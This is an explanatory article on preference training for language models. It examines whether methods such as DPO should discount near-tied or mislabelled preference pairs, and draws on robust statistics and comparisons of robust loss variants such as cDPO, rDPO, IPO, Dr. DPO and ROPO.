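# Should preference training discount the pairs people barely distinguish?

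## Preference pairs, close calls and wrong labels

Preference training is one of the last stages in building a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model can already follow instructions, and developers use comparisons to adjust which answers it gives. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. The label may come from a person or another model.

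Many preference labels record close calls, and some are wrong. Researchers have therefore proposed ways of discounting suspect pairs, so that they have less influence on the trained model. Supporters expect this to make training more robust, while critics expect the model to lose the finer distinctions between a good answer and a slightly better one. The dispute is harder to resolve partly because both sides use the word "noise" for several different problems, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

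### How a comparison becomes a training signal

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which developers sample two responses to each prompt from a model that already follows instructions, and human labellers choose between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two common scales for recording these preferences. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. An eight-point scale, which the AI company Anthropic used in early work, has no midpoint, so labellers must favour one response. Anthropic then reduced the eight levels to a win or loss before training, as other developers have done.

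When a model supplies the labels, it may score several responses to the same prompt. UltraFeedback, an early and influential dataset of this kind, paired the top-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one, which might be much worse or only slightly worse. Lambert cautions that a "chosen" response only has to beat the one it is paired with, and both can be wrong.

To learn from such labels, developers need an assumption about how quality turns into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score. The difference between two scores is the reward gap, g, the true difference in quality as the relevant people would judge it, and the chance that someone prefers A to B is the logistic function σ of that gap:

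P(A preferred to B) = σ(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

With a gap of 0, people choose A 50 times in 100. With a gap of 0.2 they choose it about 55 times, with a gap of 1 about 73 times, and with a gap of 3 about 95 times. Developers see only the choices, often just one per pair, and not the gap itself.

One way to use the formula is to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score, so that the labelled winners score higher than the losers. Developers then use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards high-scoring responses. Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate network. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization or DPO, takes the score from the language model itself, by comparing it with a frozen copy of the model from before training. For a pair with labelled winner W and labelled loser L, the model margin is

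m = β · ( log(π(W) / π₀(W)) − log(π(L) / π₀(L)) )

where π(W) is the probability that the model in training gives to W, π₀(W) is the probability under the frozen copy, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. A positive margin means that training has shifted the model towards the labelled winner. A negative one means that the model contradicts the label. The DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(m), and each training step moves the model's parameters in proportion to

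β · σ(−m) · ( ∇log π(W) − ∇log π(L) )

The bracket gives the direction of the step, which makes W more probable and L less probable. The factor σ(−m) sets the size of the step. It is about 0.95 at a margin of −3, one half at 0 and about 0.05 at +3. It is small at +3 because the model already agrees with the label and has little left to learn from it. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

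The reward gap does not appear in that expression. When training begins, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every margin is 0 and a pair that people can barely tell apart gets the same weight as an obvious one. Later, the largest weights go to pairs whose labels the model contradicts, and if such a label is wrong, DPO applies its strongest correction to a model that was right. Lambert complains that DPO weights every pair equally. Strictly, the weights do differ once training is under way, but they depend only on the model's own margin, not on any preference strength the annotator recorded.

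### Four things that pass for noise

If a user asks for a bakery name and the two responses are "The Morning Loaf" and "The Daily Crumb", most people could choose either, and the same person might choose differently tomorrow. In a near-tie like this, the reward gap is close to zero, and the label is almost random even though the annotator chose honestly.

Now suppose the question is how many days a leap year has, and the responses are "366" and "364". The gap between them is very large, but the annotator, who knows the answer, clicks the wrong button. This produces a flipped label, which marks the response the annotator doesn't prefer as the preferred one.

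Suppose a parent asks how to read a teenager's private messages. One response explains how, and the other declines and suggests a conversation. Annotators have diverging preferences if half strongly prefer the first response and half strongly prefer the second. The average looks like a tie, although no annotator found the choice close.

Finally, suppose someone asks for a summary of a news article, and three readers in four would pick summary A, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1. The annotator happens to be struck by the opening line of summary B and picks B. The choice was deliberate and matched the annotator's judgement at that moment. An honest label like this, which goes against the better response by chance, is an upset.

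The Bradley–Terry model accounts for upsets, predicting 27 in every 100 labels at a gap of 1. The fitting procedure uses their frequency to distinguish a gap of 1 from a gap of 5. If a developer deleted every upset from a pair with a true split of 75 to 25, only wins would remain, and the estimated gap would grow without limit. Accounting for flipped labels requires an extra assumption. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's choices between short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Under that assumption, about 5% of labels remain wrong however wide the gap becomes, whereas under Bradley–Terry alone the share would fall towards zero.

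Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, build the same separation into their analysis. They first draw an honest label from the Bradley–Terry model, upsets included, and then either keep or reverse it. They also show how hard it can be to tell from one label whether it was reversed. If the reward gap is known exactly and the chance of a flip is 50%, the best possible test for a flip errs about 5% of the time on a pair with a gap of 3. With a gap of 0.2, it errs about 45% of the time, barely better than guessing.

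Other researchers draw the lines differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) counts a pair as ill-labelled if the Bradley–Terry probability of the labelled winner is one half or less, and as ambiguous if it is near one half. This test cannot distinguish an upset from a flipped label on the same pair. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied. Its "tie" includes pairs on which the model's margin gives too little evidence either way, so a real near-tie is grouped with a clear difference that the model has not learned yet. *STRAPPER* (2023), on preference learning for simulated control tasks, comes closer to separating these kinds of pair. Its simulated annotators have separate settings for choosing with some randomness, making accidental errors, skipping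 a comparison and declaring two clips equal. None of these schemes accounts for diverging preferences, because under each one a pair has either one correct answer or none.

### Three ways to measure closeness

The reward gap can't be observed directly, so treating close calls differently requires a proxy for it. The three common proxies are the annotator's stated strength of preference ("slightly better", "significantly better"), agreement among several annotators, and the model margin.

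Stated strength, annotator agreement and model margin can give different answers about whether a pair is close. Suppose four annotators compare a 50-word and a 400-word explanation of inflation. Two mark the long one as significantly better, and two mark the short one as significantly better. The pair is clear by stated strength but tied by agreement. It may also be clear by model margin, since a model whose earlier training data favoured length may have a margin of 3 for the long answer. Now suppose two responses differ only in a misplaced comma, and all four annotators mark the clean version as "slightly better". Agreement is perfect, but stated strength is minimal, and the margin may be near zero because comma placement has hardly come up in training. This second example also shows a limit of the Bradley–Terry model, which uses a single number for both how reliably people choose and how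 much they care. Under that model, a unanimous choice implies a large gap even when everyone thinks the difference is trivial.

The inflation example is invented, but such pairs are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. In 11% of the pairs in one dataset and 15% in the other, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. The reward models they tested gave these pairs score differences similar to those of pairs on which annotators agreed. One widely used reward model gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 0.84 where annotators agreed on a winner, and this fell only to 0.76 where most of them had called a tie.

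A pair's margin also depends on which model measures it, and two models can show large margins in opposite directions. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, give an example from a public dataset that a reward model had labelled. The reward model put an incorrect answer 6.2 points ahead of the correct one, while the language model put the correct answer ahead by 5.5. *Less is More* (2025) reports a similar divergence between the two kinds of margin across a dataset and proposes a strict rule that gives a pair low priority if any one source shows a low margin. The rule guards against a single misleading score, but it also sets aside every pair for which only one source shows a clear margin.

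### Treatments, and the case for and against discounting

A developer who suspects a pair has five options:

- Keep it at full weight, as plain DPO does.
- Filter it out. Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs of clips that the annotator could not compare.
- Down-weight it, so that it pushes the model less. Houliston and colleagues do this where an ensemble of models gives uncertain scores.
- Reverse it, and train on the opposite label.
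- Train it as a tie, which pushes the model margin towards zero. Christiano and colleagues did this by recording "equally good" as half a win for each side.

Filtering, down-weighting and training as a tie all count as discounting. Reversal does not, because the pair keeps its influence but in the opposite direction. Luo and colleagues represent most of these options with a single reliability weight between 0 and 1 for each pair. A weight of 1 keeps the pair, a weight between one half and 1 reduces its influence, and a weight of 0 reverses it. A weight of exactly one half removes the pair's influence, which amounts to filtering it and differs from training it as a tie. If the model already has a margin of 3 between the two bakery names, filtering leaves that margin unchanged, while tie training shrinks it.

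People who favour discounting argue that a label's influence on training doesn't match its reliability. The label on a near-tie is little better than a coin toss, yet early in training it counts as much as any other. A flipped label does most of its damage later, once the model has learned enough to favour the other response. Houliston and colleagues conclude from the DPO gradient that training needs to limit the influence of both ambiguous and mislabelled pairs. Redescending estimators in statistics offer a precedent because they ignore sufficiently extreme data altogether, and several robust variants of DPO work similarly. Discounting also has experimental support. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) added near-ties to DPO training data for translation and summarisation. For translation, these were the two differing candidates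 with the closest automatic quality scores. The resulting models did worse than models trained on clear pairs alone, at almost every distance from the starting model.

Critics of discounting reply that labels that split 55 to 45 still lean the right way, and that a dataset without close pairs contains little information about the difference between a good answer and a slightly better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a model may pick up coarse habits of refusal and format "but not subtle truthfulness". Chen and colleagues themselves regard throwing ties away as wasteful, and when they switched to a preference model that gives ties their own probability, they could add the same pairs without the loss in performance. Cho and colleagues object to filtering because a flipped label becomes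 useful again once someone reverses it. Developers also cannot identify wrong labels from the model's margin alone. Many methods treat a strongly negative margin as evidence against the label, but Huang and colleagues point out that the model may instead have misjudged the pair and need to train on it.

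## What robust statistics says about rejecting data

Robust statistics is the study of how to make estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is wrong. An estimator is a rule for computing an estimate from data, such as taking the mean, and an outlier is an observation far from the pattern of the rest. Several methods for discounting preference pairs are based on ideas from this field, including Hölder-DPO, a redescending variant of DPO. Most of the theory is about measurements rather than labels, and some of it changes when the data are choices between two responses.

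Robust statistics grew out of a worry about small errors. In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Huber (2002) credits Tukey with pointing out in 1960 that standard procedures could fail badly when the data departed from their assumptions by amounts too slight to notice. In 1964, Huber responded with a family of estimators that lie between the mean and the median. *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1992), a reprint of the 1964 paper, shows that these estimators are the most robust choice, in a large-sample sense, when a small share of otherwise bell-shaped data is contaminated.

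### How much bad data an estimate survives

Suppose someone times ten bus journeys at 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 26, 27, 28, 29 and 30 minutes, and typing errors then change some of the values. Before the errors, the mean and the median are both 25. So is the trimmed mean, which here drops the smallest and largest values and averages the other eight.

| Estimator | Clean data | 30 becomes 300 | 29 also becomes 290 | Breakdown point |
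|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25 | 52 | 78.1 | 1/10 |
| Trimmed mean | 25 | 25 | 57.6 | 2/10 |
| Median | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5/10 |

The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far. Hampel introduced the idea in his 1968 thesis and published it in 1971, and Donoho and Huber gave a version for finite samples in 1983. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, state that version as

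breakdown point = (1/n) · (the smallest k for which replacing k of the n observations can move the estimate without limit)

One bad value among the ten can make the mean arbitrarily wrong. The trimmed mean can handle one bad value but not two, and the median fails only when five are bad. No estimator can handle more than about half the values being bad if adding 10 minutes to every journey also adds 10 minutes to its estimate. When five journeys are recorded as about 25 minutes and five as about 1,025, there is no way to tell from the numbers alone which five are correct.

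Dropping an extreme value doesn't cancel its effect entirely. If the 20 had become 300, the trimmed mean would have discarded the 300 at one end and a valid 21 at the other, giving 26.1.

### How hard one observation pulls

The breakdown point describes total failure. To describe ordinary damage, Hampel used the influence function, which *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) treats as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. For an estimator T and a data distribution F, it is

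IF(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [ T((1 − ε)F + ε·δₓ) − T(F) ] / ε

where δₓ is a distribution with all its weight at the value x. In other words, mix in a tiny share of data at x, and divide the change in the estimate by the size of that share.

Tukey's sensitivity curve applies the same idea to a real sample by adding one observation and multiplying the resulting change in the estimate by the new sample size. For the mean, an eleventh journey of 40 minutes gives 15, and one of 400 minutes gives 375. For the median, both give 11, as would any longer journey. The median's influence function is bounded, unlike the mean's.

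The influence function and the breakdown point can be used together to predict how far bad data shifts an estimate. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, suggests as a rule of thumb that multiplying the influence by the share of bad data predicts the shift very accurately when that share is at most a quarter of the breakdown point. For the median, that means up to about one bad observation in eight.

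Huber's estimator and Tukey's biweight, which Beaton and Tukey published in 1974, both choose the estimate T so that the pulls of all the observations cancel:

Σ ψ(uᵢ) = 0, with uᵢ = (xᵢ − T) / s

Here s measures the spread of the data, so u is an observation's distance from the fit in units of spread. The function ψ sets the pull, and up to a constant it has the same shape as the influence function. The two estimators use

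Huber: ψ(u) = u if |u| ≤ k, and ±k beyond that

Biweight: ψ(u) = u · (1 − (u/c)²)² if |u| ≤ c, and 0 beyond that

With the usual constants, k = 1.345 and c = 4.685, the pulls are as follows.

| Distance from the fit, u | Mean | Huber | Biweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.35 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.35 | 0.29 |
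| 6 | 6.00 | 1.35 | 0 |

Huber's estimator gives an outlier the same influence as a moderately distant observation. The biweight is a redescending estimator, so an observation's influence peaks at a distance of about 2.1 and then falls to zero.

The usual choice for s is the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. For the bus journeys it is 3 minutes, and multiplying by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, so s is about 4.4. When 30 becomes 300, Huber's estimate is 25.1 and the biweight's is 24.4. The nine good journeys also average 24.4, so the biweight's estimate is almost exactly what it would have been without the error.

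That recovery is the case for redescending, which means bringing the pull back to zero. The gain is in accuracy. Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that, with a symmetric loss and a fixed scale, a bounded pull that never decreases already gives a breakdown point of one half, which redescending cannot improve.

### What rejection costs

A redescending estimator can have several answers. Suppose six journeys take 22, 23, 24, 26, 27 and 28 minutes, and four take 78, 79, 81 and 82 because a bridge was closed. The median absolute deviation gives an s of 7.4, so the biweight gives no weight to anything more than about 35 minutes from the fit. Starting the calculation at the median leads to 25 and starting at 82 leads to 80, and both are answers because the pulls cancel exactly at each. Huber's estimator has a single answer, 31.6, which is longer than any of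 the ordinary journeys and much shorter than any of the delayed ones.

The long journeys were real, but the fit that ends at 25 gives them no weight. Diverging preferences raise the same problem, because a method that starts near the majority view can treat a minority's honest labels as errors.

The result also depends on the measure of spread. With 300 among the bus journeys, the standard deviation is 87 minutes, and 300 is 2.8 standard deviations above the mean of 52. A common rule flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean, so it would not flag the five-hour journey. No single value in a sample of ten can fail that test, however large it is. The textbook chapter *Robust estimators* gives the reason: outliers distort the mean and variance so much that these estimates may hide them. The median absolute deviation is still 3 minutes with the error included, and on that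 scale the 300 is about 60 units out.

Even the median absolute deviation can fail when values repeat. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives a sample of eleven numbers in which 1.3 appears five times. Changing one other number to 1.3 gives that value a majority, and the median absolute deviation drops to zero. Measured in units of that spread, every other value is then infinitely far from the fit, so a redescending estimator would reject them all. Ratings on a five-point preference scale repeat far more often than bus times do.

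Discounting good data also reduces efficiency. On clean bell-shaped data, the median needs about 57% more observations than the mean for the same precision. The biweight with c = 4.685 needs only about 5% more, but lowering c to 3.14, so that it rejects more, raises that to 25%. According to Huber, Tukey thought that users could treat all efficiencies between 90% and 100% as nearly the same. Huber faults the biweight because an observation's pull on the estimate falls too steeply as it gets farther from the rest, though he concedes that users might never notice. He also thinks that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point close to 50% is just as foolish as uncritically using a procedure with one below 5%.

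Masking and swamping are harder to see. In masking, bad observations distort the fit so much that they no longer look unusual, as the 300 did under the three-standard-deviation rule. In swamping, they distort it so much that good observations look wrong. Tibshirani (2013), in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*, warns that methods for filtering mislabelled data are prone to both, because the classifiers used to find errors are trained on the faulty labels. Similarly, correct labels that favour short answers would look wrong under a preference model trained on many flipped labels that favour long ones.

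Tibshirani's test on real data shows how hard it can be to identify mislabeled examples. In a set of 62 tissue samples, biological evidence suggested that nine had the wrong label. Her method allows a separate shift in the predicted probability for each observation but penalizes those shifts. It flagged seven of the nine and nothing else, while some earlier methods had also flagged healthy samples. She adds that a poor fit doesn't prove a label wrong. The example may be an important exception, or the model may rest on a bad assumption, and either way filtering out the example discards useful information.

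These problems worsen when each observation has many features. Po-Ling Loh cautions in lecture notes that cleaning data before a standard analysis is unreliable, since outliers can be hard to recognise without first making a robust fit. Donoho and Gasko (1992) show in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* that various estimators that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have a breakdown point of at most 1/(d + 1) in d dimensions, which is one third in two dimensions and 1% in 99. The result is about averages, so it doesn't carry over directly to language models, but it counts against the intuition that deleting suspicious data is the cautious option.

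### When the data are labels

A label takes only two values, so it can't be far out of range, as when 30 is recorded as 300. In *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, Victoria-Feser (2002) identifies two sources of trouble in logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes: wrong labels and extreme values of the features used to predict the labels. Observations with both problems do the most damage.

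Logistic regression is close to preference training. If a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features (its length, say, or its number of factual errors), the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ( w · (features of A − features of B) )

which is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses. The weights w are its slopes.

In ordinary linear regression, a single added outlier can make the slopes arbitrarily large. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that added outliers can't do this to the usual logistic fit, as long as the original data overlap, meaning that no weighted sum of the features separates the two outcomes. Outliers can instead shrink the slopes toward zero, which statisticians call implosion. With d features, 2d well-placed outliers are always enough to bring the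 slopes arbitrarily close to zero. For ten features and 1,000 observations, that is 20 outliers, or about 2% of the enlarged dataset.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose a dataset has 100 ordinary pairs and one mislabeled pair whose feature difference is 1,000. A slope of zero treats every pair as a coin toss, which gives each a loss of log 2, about 0.69, for a total of about 70. With a slope of 1, the mislabeled pair alone has a loss of about 1,000. Any slope above 0.07 gives that pair a larger loss than the total for all the pairs at slope zero, so the best fit must have a smaller slope.

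Croux and colleagues also simulated this effect with 1,000 datasets of 100 observations and two features. To each dataset they added 11 observations with reversed labels and features spread about three times as widely. The estimated slopes, whose true value was 0.14 each, fell to about 0.02 on average, but the model's accuracy on the original observations fell only from 63.8% to 59.4%. An analyst couldn't rely on the standard errors to detect the problem, because they don't grow when slopes shrink toward zero, as they do when slopes grow very large.

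Implosion would make a preference model treat every pair as close to a tie. It would predict a probability near 50% for a pair with a reward gap of 2, on which people agree 88% of the time. If all the weights shrank in proportion, the model would still rank responses correctly but would no longer distinguish a slight improvement from a large one, and a test that counted only correct rankings would miss the problem. In the extreme case, the rankings become unreliable too. When Croux and colleagues added one contradictory outlier to a medical dataset of 39 observations and moved it further and further out, accuracy fell towards 50%.

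It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models. The proof relies on a linear model and on features that can be arbitrarily extreme, whereas a large network may be able to memorise one bad pair without changing how it scores the others. Random flips cause a milder form of the problem even without extreme features. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the labels on a pair with a gap of 5 will look like those for a gap of about 2.1.

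Croux and colleagues propose giving no weight to observations with extreme features, whatever their labels. In the simulation, this brought the slopes back almost to their true values, with accuracy at 63.5%. But on clean data, it nearly doubled the mean squared error of the slopes.

A more obvious remedy is to drop the labels that the model finds least likely. Čížek (2006), in *Trimmed Likelihood-based Estimation in Binary Regression Models*, showed that this fails even when no labels are corrupted. In clean data, the least likely labels are genuine upsets. Removing them makes the model too confident, and more data don't correct the error. In the extreme, trimming removes the overlap between the two outcomes and leaves the slopes with no finite best value, so a method meant to stop the slopes from shrinking to zero can send them to infinity. Croux and colleagues cite an earlier result by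 Christmann that the number of observations someone must replace to send the slopes to infinity equals the number in the overlap.

Čížek's solution is to trim observations without looking at their labels. His estimator ranks them by the probability the model gives to the likelier outcome, drops those with the highest and keeps those near 50–50. This removes the bias in large samples, but it makes the estimates less accurate. In simulations with 100 clean observations, of which it kept 75, its mean squared error was 1.01, against 0.26 for the usual fit. Using it only to set the weights for a second fit reduced the error to 0.35.

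Chi and Scott (2018) show in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* that implosion can hide a feature altogether. When they added five or ten outliers to data with one relevant feature and 999 irrelevant ones, a standard feature-selection method could no longer separate the relevant feature from the noise. Their smoother approach is to minimise the squared difference between each label and its predicted probability p, which multiplies an observation's usual pull by p(1 − p). That factor is largest for a predicted tie, at 0.25, and falls to about 0.05 when the model predicts 95% and 0.01 at 99%. A label that contradicts a confident prediction therefore loses nearly all its pull.

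### Robust and useless

A high breakdown point doesn't show that an estimator is good. Davies and Gather give the example of an estimator for logistic regression that sets every slope to zero, whatever the data. Corrupted data can't change those slopes, so the estimator's breakdown point is 1, the highest possible.

For bus journeys, one can rule out an estimator that always gives the same answer by requiring the estimate to rise by 10 minutes when every journey takes 10 minutes longer. The corresponding requirement in logistic regression is that swapping the two labels must reverse the sign of every slope. An estimator that always sets every slope to zero still meets this requirement, because minus zero is zero. Preference training has the same problem. Before its first training step, a DPO model has learned nothing, yet it is perfectly robust to flipped labels because its margin is 0 on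 every pair however many are flipped.

Statisticians disagree about whether an estimate stuck at zero has broken down. Genton and Lucas (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, think an estimate has broken down if it "no longer conveys useful information on the uncontaminated data". Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, insist that breakdown means a large error. They imagine a law requiring German insurers to assume a male life expectancy of 75. That figure ignores all data but does little harm because it is roughly right, whereas 65 would be ruinous.

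For preference models, Genton and Lucas have the stronger argument. A fixed life expectancy can be nearly right for most customers, but a model that calls every pair a tie is wrong about every pair with a substantial reward gap. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (He, 2005) suggests that a classification rule has broken down when it does no better than a random guess, a standard that fits preference models. The paper also says that there is usually no good reason to seek the highest possible breakdown point, since robustness has to be weighed against other qualities. Someone who proposes a robust preference loss therefore needs to show what the model still learns from good labels, as well as how many bad ones it can withstand.

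### Near-ties are close to the fit

The estimators described here limit the influence of observations that are far from the fit or have extreme features, and a near-tie need not be either. If the model's margin on a near-tie is close to zero, either label differs from the predicted probability by about 0.5. When the model assigns 95% probability to one outcome and the label records the other, because of an upset or a flipped label, the difference is 0.95. Chi and Scott's weights and Čížek's trimming both favour observations that the model places near 50–50. A near-tie looks like an outlier only when the model is wrongly confident about it, and in that case it may be the model that needs correcting.

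One branch of robust statistics treats close calls as fragile. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) studies how to combine many people's rankings into one. If 51 voters in 100 prefer A to B, changing two votes reverses the order, whereas at 95 to 5 it takes 46. The paper's method gives similar items a shared rank, which was more robust than a strict order in its experiments. This supports reporting a tie when the votes are close. But the method keeps the close votes, because it needs them to detect that two items are similar. Robust statistics justifies limiting the influence of a confidently contradicted label, but on its own it doesn't justify dropping a pair because people found it hard to choose.

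## How training losses weight close calls and contradicted labels

DPO gives a pair with model margin m the weight σ(−m), which is 0.95 at −3, 0.50 at 0 and 0.05 at +3. Most robust variants of DPO change only this weight in the training step. If a variant's loss on a pair is L(m), its weight is −dL/dm, the rate at which the loss falls as the margin grows. A negative weight moves the model towards the labelled loser instead of the labelled winner.

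The weight at −3 shows how a loss treats a contradicted label, which could be a flipped label, an upset, or a correct label that the model hasn't learned yet. The weight at 0 shows how it treats a pair the model is undecided about, as the model should be on a near-tie.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

The simplest variants assume that a fixed share c of the labels is wrong and treat every pair alike. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, trains on a blend of each label and its reverse:

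loss = −(1 − c) · log σ(m) − c · log σ(−m)

weight = σ(−m) − c

With c = 0.1, the weight is 0.85 at a margin of −3, 0.40 at 0 and −0.05 at +3. It crosses zero at a margin of about 2.2, beyond which the loss reduces the margin. This prevents the model from assigning very high confidence to any label, right or wrong. It does little to discount contradicted labels, because it subtracts the same 0.1 from every pair's DPO weight. That is a fifth of the weight for a near-tie, but only about a tenth for a label contradicted at −3.

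Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed rDPO, which subtracts the reversed label's loss instead of adding it and then divides by 1 − 2c:

loss = [ −(1 − c) · log σ(m) + c · log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2c)

weight = σ(−m) + c / (1 − 2c)

If c is the true flip rate, the average of this loss over possible flips equals the DPO loss on the clean label. The reversed terms cancel, leaving 1 − 2c times the clean loss, and dividing by 1 − 2c restores the scale. Leaving out the division makes every step smaller, by a fifth when c = 0.1, but doesn't change the best fit. Using the wrong sign between the two terms does change it. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, print cDPO with a minus sign between its terms instead of a plus, which turns it into rDPO without the division.

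The two corrections can give very different margins. Suppose a pair has a reward gap of 3, so that 95% of labels favour A, and a random tenth of all labels are then flipped. Now 86% of the labels favour A. With enough labels, DPO learns a margin of 1.8. cDPO shrinks the preference further, to 79% and a margin of 1.3, while rDPO recovers the original 95% and the margin of 3.

Randomly flipping labels distorts the learned preference much less for close calls than for clear ones. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that flips at rate c move the preference probability that DPO learns by 2c · |p − ½|, where p is the true probability. At a flip rate of 10%, a 95% preference falls by nine percentage points and a 55% preference by one.

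The correction in rDPO keeps a pair's weight from ever falling to zero. With c = 0.1, the weight is 0.17 at a margin of +3 and stays above 0.125 however large the margin becomes, so the loss on a single pair has no minimum. The effects of opposite labels can balance on average, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair. A model large enough to memorise individual pairs could therefore keep lowering the loss by widening its margins. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the trained model's error contains the factor 1/(1 − 2c), which rises from 1.25 at a flip rate of 10% to 5 at 40%.

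Both methods depend on the choice of c. Liang and colleagues show that flipped labels leave rDPO's best fit unchanged only if c equals the true flip rate, and cDPO's only if c is one half. But at one half, cDPO trains every pair as a tie, so its best margin is 0 everywhere and it learns no preferences.

A developer who knows the flip rate could instead write down the exact probability of the observed label, flips included. Luo and colleagues point out that cDPO's loss is an upper bound on the resulting loss:

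loss = −log [ (1 − c) · σ(m) + c · σ(−m) ]

weight = (1 − 2c) · σ(m) · σ(−m) / [ (1 − c) · σ(m) + c · σ(−m) ]

With c = 0.1, by contrast, this weight peaks at 0.50 at a margin of −1.1, then falls towards zero as the margin becomes more negative, reaching 0.26 at −3. Once the model is confident enough, a label that contradicts it is more likely to have been flipped by mistake than to reflect a real preference for the lower-scored response, so the label has less and less effect on training. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives this formula with c = 0.05.

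Cho and colleagues describe RE-PO as a method that estimates the probability that each label is correct and divides the pair's influence between the reported label and its reverse. With a fixed flip rate and the DPO loss, this method gives the same weight as the exact likelihood.

### A fixed target for every pair

Identity Preference Optimization, or IPO, addresses a different problem. If every label on a pair agrees, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the model can overfit and drift far from its frozen copy. IPO uses a squared loss with a target:

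loss = ( m/β − 1/(2β) )²

weight proportional to ½ − m

IPO's target margin is one half for every pair with a single label, whether the responses are two interchangeable bakery names or a right and a wrong answer about the number of days in a leap year. If many people label the same pair and a share p of them prefers response A, the target becomes p − ½, so an even split gives zero. The target reflects how close the call was only when developers collect repeated labels.

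IPO weights contradicted labels as an ordinary mean would. When scaled to match DPO at a margin of 0, IPO's weight is 3.5 at a margin of −3 and 9.5 at −9, and it keeps growing as the margin falls.

### Losses that ease off when the model disagrees

Dr. DPO, ROPO and Hölder-DPO reduce the weight of a pair when the model strongly contradicts its label. All three compute this weight without estimating the flip rate.

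Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Dr. DPO. Its loss applies to the dataset as a whole, with a constant β′ that controls how strongly the method discounts pairs:

loss = −β′ · log [ average of σ(m)^(1/β′) ]

weight = σ(−m) · σ(m)^(1/β′) / [ average of σ(m)^(1/β′) ]

The extra factor is large for pairs on which the model agrees with the label. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a clean pair, whose label the model gives a probability of about 90%, and a flipped pair, whose label it gives about 37%. With β′ = 0.1, the extra factor is about 2 for the clean pair and almost 0 for the flipped one. The effect is much weaker with their default of β′ = 1, which still gives the flipped pair a total weight of 0.37, compared with 0.14 for the clean pair. Plain DPO would give the flipped pair 0.63 and the clean pair 0.10.

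The "Dr." in Dr. DPO stands for "distributionally robustifying", after distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst case among datasets similar to the training data. This normally gives more weight to examples the model fits badly. Dr. DPO's formula gives them less, because it uses the reweighting that makes the labels look most likely. Wu and colleagues prove that the loss on an "ideal" reweighting of the data exceeds the Dr. DPO loss by at most a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. This result can't cover every similar dataset, because the original data counts as one, and the plain DPO loss on it is never lower than the Dr. DPO loss and is usually higher.

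ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, adds a second term to the DPO loss:

loss proportional to −log σ(m) + α · σ(−m)

weight = [ 4α / (1 + α)² ] · σ(−m) · ( 1 + α · σ(m) )

With the default α = 14, the weight peaks at a margin of −0.14 and falls to a quarter of that peak for extreme contradictions. Liang and colleagues keep the DPO term partly because it produces softer preferences, which they think could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

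ROPO also filters, alternating between training the model and dropping the pairs with the highest loss, 20% of them in the main experiments. For each prompt lost this way, it samples new responses, treats them as worse than the original responses, and adds back the resulting pair with the lowest loss. The procedure converges because neither step can increase the total loss, but convergence doesn't show that the discarded labels were wrong. Because the quota is fixed, it removes a fifth of the pairs even from a clean dataset, which risks the overconfidence that Čížek found when trimming the least likely labels.

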